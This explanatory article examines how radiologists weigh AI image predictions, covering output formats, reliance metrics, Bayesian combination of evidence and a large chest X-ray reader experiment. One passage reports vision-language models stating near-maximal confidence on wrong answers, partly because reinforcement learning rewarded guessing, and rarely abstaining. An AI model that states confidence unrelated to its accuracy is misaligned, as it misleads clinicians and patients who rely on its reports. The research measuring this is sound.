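# How well clinicians can tell when an AI prediction is wrong, and why radiologists differ in their response to AI error

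## What an AI tool shows a radiologist and how its use is scored

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans, ultrasound and mammograms. They have had software that analyzes these images for about thirty years. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, the early programs were rule-based, meaning that engineers defined by hand the shapes, sizes and textures to look for. Current programs use neural networks, which learn the relevant patterns from large collections of example images. Knowable Magazine reports that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

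AI tools for radiology are sometimes wrong, and nearly all leave the final answer to the doctor, so their benefit depends on whether the doctor can tell a correct result from a wrong one. Researchers still disagree about whether doctors rely on AI too much or too little. In some experiments, radiologists follow wrong results and make errors they would not otherwise have made, while in others they give the AI's information less weight than it deserves. The disagreement comes partly from what the tools displayed and partly from how researchers scored their use.

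### What appears on the screen

Most results are based on a number, and some tools display it. The system for an eye disease in *Developing and Evaluating an AI-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis System for Retinal Disease*, for example, shows a progress bar for each form of the disease. The network first produces a raw score for each option. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the final numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do. Only testing can show whether they are accurate as probabilities, meaning that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 have the disease.

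A yes/no flag is such a number with a cut-off applied. BoneView, a fracture detector from the Paris company Gleamer, has two cut-offs. Version 1.2.0, which *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* tested on spine X-rays, marks a possible fracture with a dashed box and the label "Doubt" at 50 to 89 percent confidence, and a likely fracture with a solid box and the label "Positive" from 90 percent up. A vertebra at 89 percent therefore gets the same box as one at 50 percent, and a different box from one at 90 percent.

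Some AI tools give the radiologist only a flag. Triage software moves urgent scans up the queue, and FDA's *Product Classification* excludes any output from its image analysis beyond the notification, so the radiologist has to find any abnormality unaided. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes this process with one hospital's image viewer, which accepts a priority score for sorting the worklist and a short text explaining the score.

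Other tools mark a location on the image. One from the company DeepHealth, which the FDA cleared in September 2026, detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are (*FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). The mark may be a box or a heat map, which is a layer of colour over the image. In the mammography experiment *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, green meant no expected malignancy, yellow a low probability and red a high one. A senior radiologist drew those maps for the experiment, whereas a real heat map is calculated from the network. The eye-disease system uses a common method called Grad-CAM, which works out how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on each area of one of the network's internal layers, then colours the image to match. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial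 intelligence* found that 59 percent of clinicians preferred a colour map on chest X-rays, while 69 percent of radiologists preferred greyscale.

Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), where 1 means a normal breast and 5 means a finding that is very probably cancer. An AI tool can give its result on the same scale. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, readers gave each lesion a BI-RADS category and a finer score from 1 to 100, with each category covering 20 points. When they read exams with AI help, they could check the AI's suspicion score before finalizing their own ratings.

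The newest form of AI output is a drafted report. In 2026 the FDA gave at least three such products its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. Cognita's chest X-ray model was reportedly the first generative AI in radiology to receive it (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*). Aidoc followed in June with a tool that covers more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes software that drafts a report from the current image, earlier images and the patient's history, for the radiologist to edit and approve. In the company's internal tests on 14 kinds of finding, the draft contained on average 63 percent of the abnormalities that a radiologist reading alone had missed,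 and omitted the rest. A draft is probably also harder to check than a box on an image, because the radiologist has to judge every sentence and consider what the draft leaves out.

### What "opaque" means

People call an AI tool opaque, or a "black box", when it gives a result without steps that a doctor could follow and check. A doctor can ask a colleague for the reasons behind a second opinion, but a neural network turns an image into a result through millions of multiplications and additions, using values set during training. An engineer could print every one of these calculations and still not find a step that corresponds to "the edge of this nodule is irregular".

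Hospital software has warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations for decades, and doctors override about half of those warnings, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told *Knowable Magazine*. They can do so sensibly because they know the medical rule behind the warning. With an AI image tool, though, the doctor can compare the result only with the image and the patient's history. If the tool flags a spot and the doctor looks again and sees nothing, the doctor can't tell from the screen whether the tool is wrong or has detected something too faint for a human eye. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described this dilemma to the magazine.

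A heat map shows roughly which part of an image influenced the AI's prediction, but not why. A red patch at the top of a lung could mark a tumour or a pair of overlapping ribs that the network misclassified.

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand who used AI chest X-ray tools daily. Both groups took transparency to mean usable information about a system's reasoning and limits, and neither asked for a full account of the algorithm. One radiologist had learned what her tool often gets wrong and rechecked those findings. Knowing a tool's common errors is useful, but it cannot establish whether the tool is wrong in a particular case.

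### How researchers score a tool or a reader

Scoring requires a set of correct answers, called the reference standard, which may come from biopsy results or the opinion of an expert panel. The choice of standard can change which AI results count as errors. A result is a false negative if the AI misses disease that is present according to the standard, and a false positive if it flags disease that is absent.

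Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a tool or reader calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* gives both for a generative model that screened 97,651 studies for unexpected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Sensitivity was 72.7 percent and specificity 99.9 percent. In other words, the model missed about 27 of every 100 such cases and raised a false alarm in about one of every 1,000 studies without one. (How far to believe any single flag depends as well on how common the disease is.)

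Both figures depend on the cut-off. If doctors counted only BoneView's solid boxes and not its dashed ones, they would see fewer false alarms but miss some real fractures.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, which many papers call AUC) does not depend on a choice of cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order of the scores matters, halving every probability on the screen would not change the AUROC, even though the doctor would now see 45 percent instead of 90.

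Checking calibration would reveal that fault. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 cases it gives an 80 percent probability of disease have the disease. Calibration can also be measured in readers. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* measured it as mean confidence minus mean accuracy, on a scale from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence).

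Most of the evidence on doctors comes from reader studies, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of past cases under different conditions. The effect of AI assistance is a reader's performance with the AI minus their performance without it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

### Agreement and correctness

On a yes/no question, the AI is either right or wrong, and the radiologist's final answer either agrees with it or doesn't, which gives four combinations. The table shows how many of 100 invented cases fall into each combination for two invented radiologists who use the same tool.

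| | Final answer agrees with AI | Final answer disagrees with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (85 cases)** | Correct: Reader A 83, Reader B 76 | Error: Reader A 2, Reader B 9 |
| **AI wrong (15 cases)** | Error: Reader A 13, Reader B 6 | Correct: Reader A 2, Reader B 9 |

Reader A gets 83 + 2 = 85 cases right, and Reader B gets 76 + 9 = 85. Someone who copied the AI without looking at the images would also score 85.

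Telling who relied too much on the AI requires knowing what each reader thought before seeing its results. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI result when the reader's own answer would have been right. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct AI result and making an error because of it. Suppose both readers first read the images alone, both got the same 80 right, and neither changed an answer the AI agreed with.

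| First reading | AI result | Cases | Reader A ends right | Reader B ends right | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 70 | 70 | None |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 13 | 6 | Under-reliance: A 2, B 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 | Over-reliance: A 8, B 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 | Shared error: A 5, B 5 |
| | **Total** | **100** | **85** | **85** | |

Both readers' scores rose from 80 to 85, so the effect of AI assistance is +5 points for each. But Reader A should keep more first readings, while Reader B should change more of them. A reader who always chose correctly between their first reading and the AI's would have scored 95.

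The difference matters once the tool becomes less accurate. Brady and colleagues warn that error rates in use can differ substantially from those in testing, for instance when a hospital has different scanners or patients. Suppose a new scanner makes the AI wrong in ten of the 70 cases in the top row. If both readers keep accepting and rejecting its answers at the same rates, Reader B's score falls to 84 and Reader A's to 77, which is lower than Reader A scored alone.

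Researchers score the shared errors in the bottom row in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, most of them with lay participants. Ten followed an older convention that counts every acceptance of a wrong result as over-reliance, which would give Reader A 13 such cases and Reader B six. Another ten followed a scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leaves the shared errors out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why: when a person's first answer matches the AI's, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The two answers match in 75 of the 100 invented cases, leaving 25 for comparing the two readers.

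Schemmer's scheme yields two rates, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives their formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Reader A did so in 13 of 15 such cases (87 percent) and Reader B in 6 of 15 (40 percent). Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Reader A did so in 2 of 10 such cases (20 percent) and Reader B in 9 of 10 (90 percent). Automation bias is the general tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Some writers, including Brady and colleagues, use the term as a synonym for over-reliance, although over-reliance is a count of errors rather than a tendency.

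Real studies can produce results much like Reader A's. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the readers' AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.900 with the AI. The AI's result differed from the reference standard in 12 percent of cases, and the readers followed 70 percent of its false-negative results and about three-quarters of its false-positive ones. They would surely have made some of those errors without the AI, so the percentages give only an upper bound on over-reliance.

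Agreement rates are no better than accuracy as a guide to how well readers can tell when an AI is wrong. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, consultants agreed with the AI 84.1 percent of the time and junior residents 81.4 percent. But when they disagreed with the AI, the consultants were right about 45 percent of the time and the junior residents about 33 percent.

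### The doctor as the check on the tool

Manufacturers sell most of these products as aids, and US law describes them that way. Under the device rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, software that detects and characterises disease does not replace a clinician's complete review of the image. The manufacturer must show that readers perform better with the product, on measures such as sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve, and must list situations in which the product may fail. Both invented readers would count as improved, because the rules do not name over-reliance as a measure.

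In a letter dated April 1, 2026, the FDA refused to exempt certain detection, diagnosis and triage tools from premarket review, partly because of the risk of false results, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

After an AI tool is cleared, the radiologist has to find its few wrong results among many right ones. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would step in if a radiologist accepted 99 of 100 results from a tool with 95 percent accuracy. At that accuracy, at least four of the accepted results must be wrong. Her check would catch Reader A, who accepted 96 results from a tool that was right in 85 cases, but it would miss Reader B, who accepted a more plausible 82 results, six of them wrong.

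Brady and colleagues advise hospitals to ask, for each kind of AI error, how likely someone is to notice it and how likely someone is to then correct it. They also write that users typically identify a diagnostic or triage tool's failures before the report is final, but they give no figure for this.

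## Why a single prediction is hard to check

A radiologist has to decide about one patient using a tool whose published accuracy describes thousands of past patients. Even when the tool's sensitivity and specificity figures are correct, they aren't enough to make that decision because they don't account for how common the disease is.

### From average accuracy to one patient

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease it is designed to detect. The tool flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so a flag is right 50 percent of the time. Suppose a screening programme then uses the same tool on 10,000 people, of whom only 0.5 percent have the disease. The tool flags 45 of the 50 who have it and 995 of the 9,950 who don't, so a flag is right in 45 of 1,040 cases, or about 4 percent.

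A radiologist in that programme who dismissed every flag without looking would be right about 96 percent of the flagged cases, but would also dismiss all 45 cases of disease that the tool had found. Distrusting flags can therefore be reasonable in most cases and still be a bad policy.

The calculation is shorter with odds. This tool flags 90 percent of diseased patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, so a flag is nine times as likely in a diseased patient. This ratio of 9 is called the likelihood ratio. If 10 percent of patients have the disease, the odds of disease before the flag are 1:9, and multiplying by 9 gives 9:9, or even odds. If 0.5 percent have it, the odds go from 1:199 to 9:199, which is the same 4 percent as before.

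Both situations can occur on one image, since many chest X-ray tools report a dozen or more findings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied radiologists who read the chest X-rays of 324 Stanford patients. The expert panel that served as the reference standard judged the two broad findings at the centre of the analysis to be present in 14.7 percent of cases on average, compared with an average of 1.3 percent across all the findings in the study. If the invented 90-percent tool flagged a finding of each frequency, the two flags would look the same on the screen, but the common finding would be real 61 percent of the time and the rare one 11 percent.

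### Reading the image again

A second look at the image can settle a doubtful flag if the radiologist overlooked the abnormality the first time, because the tool's mark shows where to look. It helps much less if the radiologist lacks the skill to recognize the abnormality, because the same limit affects the second look. The hospital bought the tool partly to make up for such limits.

Even without AI, competent readers often disagree. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two board-certified radiologists answered the same question about 200 chest X-rays, half of which contained the finding they were asked about. They gave the same answer on 81 percent, so one of them had to be wrong on each of the other 38 or so. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62.

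Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to which readings are reliable. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, reported on a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. On difficult X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses fell to about 37 percent, while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) examined how radiologists used words such as "likely" in 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. How well those words matched the actual frequency of disease varied considerably between radiologists and between diseases. Under the paper's method, radiologists would replace "present" and "likely" with "may" when reporting edema, or fluid in the lungs. So a radiologist who weighs their own reading against the AI's often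 misjudges how reliable each one is.

### Missing feedback

Radiologists could learn where an AI tool tends to be wrong if they found out in each case whether they or the tool had been right. Agarwal and colleagues give two reasons why radiologists mostly can't find this out. First, most chest conditions have no definitive test. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged. Second, when a test exists, whether doctors order it depends on what the radiologist recommended. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

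Some errors are easier to discover than others. If a radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient may have a biopsy, and the negative result shows that the flag was wrong. If the radiologist overrules a correct flag and reports the image as normal, probably nobody orders a biopsy. The error is then discovered only if the patient returns with symptoms, perhaps years later and at another hospital. The same is true when the AI misses a disease and the radiologist accepts its negative result. A radiologist who learns from such feedback will hear about the tool's false alarms more than its useful catches or its misses, and could easily conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the tool raises too many alarms but is otherwise safe.

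Researchers have the same difficulty when they need correct answers for a reader study. Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai for the probability of each finding, and counted the finding as present if the average exceeded 50 percent. For the two main findings, the panel's average was statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent in about 30 percent of cases. The panel had the patient's history and still could not clearly settle those cases, and a radiologist at work normally has less help.

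### When the AI and the doctor see the same thing

A second opinion is most useful when it is based on different evidence. But an AI tool and a radiologist usually use the same image, and the radiologist has already seen part of what the AI detects.

Suppose a radiologist uses the tool with a likelihood ratio of 9 on a patient whose starting odds of disease are 1:9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow, which is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. That likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. If the AI then flags the image and its flag is independent evidence, the radiologist should multiply the odds by 9, which raises them to 36:9, a probability of 80 percent.

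But suppose the AI flags every faint shadow of this kind, whether or not it is disease. The flag then shows only that there is a shadow, so the right probability is still 31 percent. The AI can still have a good overall record. Suppose it flags every patient with an obvious abnormality or a faint shadow, and no one else. Of 100 diseased patients, 54 have an obvious abnormality and 36 have a faint shadow. Of 100 healthy patients, one seems to have an obvious abnormality and nine have a faint shadow. The AI therefore flags 90 diseased patients and 10 healthy ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9 over all patients, but its flag adds nothing once the radiologist has seen the abnormality or shadow.

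Real tools fall between complete independence and complete overlap. The AI in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 that gives a probability for each finding from the X-ray alone. They sorted the cases by the panel's answer, then compared CheXpert's probabilities with those of radiologists who had not seen the AI's output. Even among cases without the finding, the radiologists gave higher probabilities where CheXpert did. Because CheXpert and the radiologists tended to be misled by the same images, agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems.

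The radiologists had some information that CheXpert lacked. Among cases with the same AI prediction, they gave higher probabilities when the finding was present. CheXpert alone had an AUROC of 0.85, and a statistical model that combined its predictions with the radiologists' unaided ones reached 0.88. Some of this information probably came from the patient's history, which CheXpert did not receive. For instance, an opacity suggests pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

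CheXpert has had many successors, and the overlap will differ from one product to another. A newer model that detects things no radiologist can see would overlap less, while one that learned mainly to reproduce radiologists' reports might overlap more. A product's sensitivity and specificity don't show how much overlap there is.

### A formula for combining the two readings

Agarwal and colleagues use a formula, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980, to describe how a doctor might combine the evidence well or badly:

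log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(odds after the doctor's own reading)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the worked example into addition, so each source of evidence can have a weight. The weight *b* applies to the AI, and *d* applies to the doctor's own reading, including what the doctor knows about how common the disease is. A doctor who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The paper defines automation bias as *b* > *d*, which is narrower than the usual definition, and automation neglect as *b* < *d*.

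A doctor can also use the wrong likelihood ratio for the AI, a mistake the formula treats separately from the weights. The correct ratio is the one for patients who look to this doctor as this patient does. In the example of complete overlap, that ratio is 1, but a doctor with signal dependence neglect uses the ratio for patients in general, which is 9. The table shows the probability such a doctor reaches in the worked example, starting from 31 percent with *d* = 1.

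| Weight *b* on the AI's flag | Effective likelihood ratio | Doctor's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the flag) | 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 57% |
| 1 | 9 | 80% |
| 2 | 81 | 97% |

If the flag is independent evidence, the correct answer is 80 percent, and the doctor in the third row gives that answer. If it adds nothing, the correct answer is 31 percent, and only the doctor who ignores the flag is right.

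Whether a wrong probability does harm depends on the decision. In the model, a doctor acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a median ratio of one half from the radiologists' follow-up recommendations. A ratio of one half means recommending follow-up when the probability of disease is above one in three.

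They then prove that access to the AI cannot make a doctor's decisions worse on average if the doctor only underweights it, provided that *d* = 1 and the doctor allows for the overlap. An underweighted result moves the doctor toward the correct probability but never past it. Suppose the flag is independent and *b* is 0.5. The doctor goes from 31 to 57 percent and recommends follow-up, as someone at the correct 80 percent would. If follow-up required 70 percent, the doctor at 57 percent would wrongly decline it, but would also have declined it without the AI. Underweighting loses part of the AI's benefit but adds no errors on average, although an individual patient can still end up worse off.

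Overweighting has no such guarantee. Suppose a doctor would operate only if the probability were above 90 percent. At the correct probability of 80 percent, the doctor would not operate, and would not have operated before seeing the AI's result either. With *b* = 2, the doctor reaches 97 percent and operates.

The condition that *d* = 1 also matters. A doctor who gives half weight to everything, including their own reading, can abandon a correct decision because of an AI result that supports it. Suppose the doctor's own odds are 5:1, or 83 percent, the AI's likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the doctor acts above 80 percent. The correct combined odds are 6:1, or 86 percent. Giving both half weight reduces the odds to √6:1, or 71 percent, so the doctor no longer acts.

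The paper's second proposition is that ignoring the overlap can do harm at any positive weights. The doctor in the worked example starts at 31 percent, just below the one-in-three threshold, and should stay there if the flag adds nothing new. Counting the flag as new evidence raises the doctor's estimate above the threshold at every positive weight in the table. The weights that best described the radiologists in the experiment, 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, would raise it to 46 percent, so a doctor can trust the AI much less than it deserves and still make an error by following it.

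The overlap between what the AI and the radiologist see can reverse the meaning of a prediction. Suppose 15 percent of patients have a disease and the AI gives this patient a 30 percent chance of having it. Taken alone, that is evidence for the disease, because it is twice the usual rate. But suppose the radiologist sees a sign for which the AI usually gives 70 percent when the disease is present. Then 30 percent is surprisingly low and should make the radiologist less suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5 percent of readings, the AI's prediction pointed one way when taken alone and the other way once they accounted for what the radiologist had seen. No radiologist could make this correction exactly, because it requires knowing what the AI usually predicts for images that look like this one to them. With prompt feedback, they might learn to make it roughly from experience.

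### Whether the model's confidence reveals its errors

If the AI's confidence were lower when it was wrong, the radiologist could accept its high-confidence results and spend more time on the others.

In 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tested this with a benchmark called RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), giving 200 cases to 16 AI models that can interpret images and answer in words. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. Each model rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 4 and could also reply "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

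The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. Accuracy had improved rapidly. In September 2025, every major model did worse than radiology trainees on the 50 cases of the first RadLE. That November, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported the first model to outperform them. Models improved less at abstaining when they were likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder, several would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

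The lab has announced a full paper that will analyze the types of error. The first RadLE deliberately used complex cases that radiologists struggle with. The second also seems hard, since radiologists scored less than half the possible points on it. Most of the models are general chat systems or research models, so the result applies more directly to drafted reports and chatbots than to a narrow tool such as a fracture detector.

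Training may explain some of the overconfidence. If a model is rewarded for each correct answer and not penalised for a wrong one, it has nothing to lose by guessing or by claiming to be sure. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) examined two models trained on medical images by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One of them, based on Qwen, gave the maximum confidence to 1,060 of 1,061 examples. The other, based on Google's MedGemma, gave it to all 1,061, so its confidence score couldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

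Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, can be low even when a model's confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. The measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. A model that assigns 95 percent confidence to every answer and is right 90 percent of the time has an error of only 5 points, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about medical images, warns that the measure can be inadequate for severely overconfident models.

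Calibration can also fail when the patients change. Suppose the invented 90-percent tool displays "50 percent" with each flag. That figure is correct in the clinic, where one in ten patients has the disease, but in the screening programme the correct figure is 4 percent. The AUROC would not reveal the error, because it would be the same in both places. A new scanner can add to the error by changing the tool's error rates too.

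Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, measured how a change of patients affects the confidence that AI models state. They gave eight open-weight models 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each showed a tumour or gross abnormality. The slices came from 150 patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which a hospital could accept the models' answers and leave only the rest to a doctor.

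For the glioma patients, no threshold on any model reduced the error rate among accepted answers to 5 percent. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which answers were correct, which should have made this easier. When they allowed a 10 percent error rate, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted for about a quarter of the slices, and each other model's for at most 2.5 percent. MedGemma-4B's average stated confidence was 95 percent, although it missed more than half of the slices with lesions.

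The threshold did so little because Gemma-4-12B's average confidence depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. Across both groups of people, its mean confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported an abnormality and 0.970 when it falsely reported one. For "no" answers, the mean was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong.

Gemma-4-12B gave higher confidence for "yes" than for "no". Among the healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, so its confidence was higher when it was wrong (a correlation of −0.82 between confidence and correctness). Among the glioma patients, "yes" was right more often than "no", and the correlation was positive. The correlation changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though for some it was close to zero in both. Recalibrating the confidence scores wouldn't improve the threshold, because an adjustment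 that keeps the answers in the same order leaves the same ones at the top.

A hospital that tested these models only on healthy people could choose one that misses many lesions. InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the fewest false alarms on the volunteers, but on the glioma patients they detected only 42 and 4 percent, respectively, of the slices with lesions. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues used fairly small models and single slices, whereas a radiologist would have the whole scan. Their two sets of images were also prepared differently, with the skull removed only from the glioma set. Differences in the images, as well as in the patients, may therefore partly explain why the models with the fewest false alarms missed so many lesions. Both the images and the patients can change when a tool moves to another hospital.

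Some models assign a diagnostic category even when they have no usable image. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced mammograms with blank images, unrelated photos or nothing at all, and included "none of the above" as an answer option. When asked for a BI-RADS category, InternVL and Qwen chose that option in 75 to 100 percent of these cases. Lingshu chose it only for the unrelated photo, and MedGemma never chose it for the invalid images.

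Training can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to its accuracy. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compared a report-writing model before and after ConRad, a reinforcement learning method that rewards accurate statements of confidence. Before the training, factual precision, roughly the share of the stated content that was correct, was 0.45 both for outputs with confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and for those with 10. Afterwards it rose steadily with confidence, from 0.47 at 6 or more to 0.56 at 8 or more and 0.64 at 10. Such scores could help a radiologist decide which passages to check first, but they wouldn't justify skipping the check, because about a third of the content was wrong even at full confidence, and the retrained model gave that rating to only 53 outputs.

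## Experiments on how far doctors move toward an AI prediction

To measure how far doctors depart from a correct combination of an AI's prediction and their own reading, researchers need each doctor's probability estimate with and without the prediction. A yes/no answer isn't enough, because a doctor's estimate can move a long way toward the AI's without changing the answer.

Two experiments collected such probabilities, one from radiologists reading chest X-rays and the other from Danish family doctors judging whether a patient had a urinary infection. In both, the doctors gave the AI's evidence too little weight on average, and they also treated evidence they already had as if it were new.

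### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in July 2023 and last updated their analysis in August 2026. They asked 227 radiologists to read the X-rays of the 324 Stanford patients. Most of the radiologists came through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and about 60 percent had used AI tools in radiology before.

For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In the four conditions, radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the clinical history, or with both. The predictions appeared as a list of percentages, with no mark on the image. The clinical history included the referring doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and any laboratory results.

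Before starting the experiment, the radiologists read how the AI tool had performed compared with other radiologists, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Only 16 percent of those who answered the closing survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues used three designs with different weaknesses. Radiologists may remember an X-ray if they read it twice, but if they read it only once, researchers can't see how the AI changed their minds.

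| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each condition | Never shows the same reader on the same patient with and without the AI |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Readers might remember earlier sessions |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients without the AI, then the same 50 with it | A second look might help by itself |

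Radiologists moved toward CheXpert's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so memory of the prediction doesn't seem to have biased the results of the second design.

The main analysis covers two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks white because fluid, pus or blood has filled it. The other is an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

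### Closer to the AI, but no more accurate

CheXpert's AUROC of 0.85 on these two findings was higher than that of 78 percent of the radiologists, so most of them would have agreed more closely with the expert panel if they had copied CheXpert's predictions. On narrower findings, it beat 89 percent of the radiologists at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but only 43 percent at detecting pneumothorax.

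Without the AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from CheXpert's by an average of 21 percentage points. Seeing CheXpert's predictions reduced that difference by 18.3 percent, or about four points.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which counts as 0 or 100 percent. A radiologist who gives 30 percent for a finding that the panel judged present is 70 points off. With only the X-ray, the average distance was 22.6 points. AI assistance made radiologists 0.3 points less accurate on average, with a standard error of 0.4. This effect is indistinguishable from zero, and a useful average gain is unlikely. The radiologists also took about 4 percent longer per patient with the AI.

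The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists 0.9 points closer to the panel, an improvement of 4 percent. The gain is small, and part of it may be because the panel had read the history too. Still, it suggests that the radiologists could use additional information when it came in a familiar form.

Some of the radiologists in the first and third designs could earn a $120 bonus for accurate answers, but the bonus made no significant difference to how much the AI helped them. Not every radiologist's result was close to zero. Forty-eight percent did better with the AI, and *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found larger gains among those who judged their own accuracy well.

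### When the AI helped and when it hurt

The average effect was near zero because the predictions helped in some cases and hurt in others. When CheXpert gave a finding a probability below 20 percent, seeing the prediction moved radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When it gave an intermediate probability, seeing the prediction moved their assessments further from the panel's and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. Too few cases had probabilities above 80 percent to say much about them.

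Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by the probability the radiologist had given without the AI. The AI made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure and less accurate when they had been nearly certain that a finding was absent. Part of that drop in accuracy would probably appear without any AI, because a radiologist who says 2 percent on one reading will tend to say something higher on another, and the higher answer is less accurate if the patient is healthy. Sorting by CheXpert's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction doesn't vary from one reading to the next.

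More evidence can't make someone who combines it correctly do worse on average, so an uncertain AI prediction should at worst be useless. The harm from uncertain predictions therefore suggests that radiologists combine the evidence incorrectly. Simply giving the AI prediction too little weight can't explain the harm either, as long as radiologists give their own reading full weight.

When CheXpert's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists gave higher probabilities with the AI than without it. Correctly combining the prediction with their own assessments would have lowered their probabilities. They had moved in the wrong direction, so changing how far they moved would not have fixed the error.

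### How the researchers estimated the weights

Estimating the weights *b* (on the AI's evidence) and *d* (on the doctor's own reading) requires three quantities for every reading. Two are the probabilities the radiologist gives on the slider, one without the AI and one with it.

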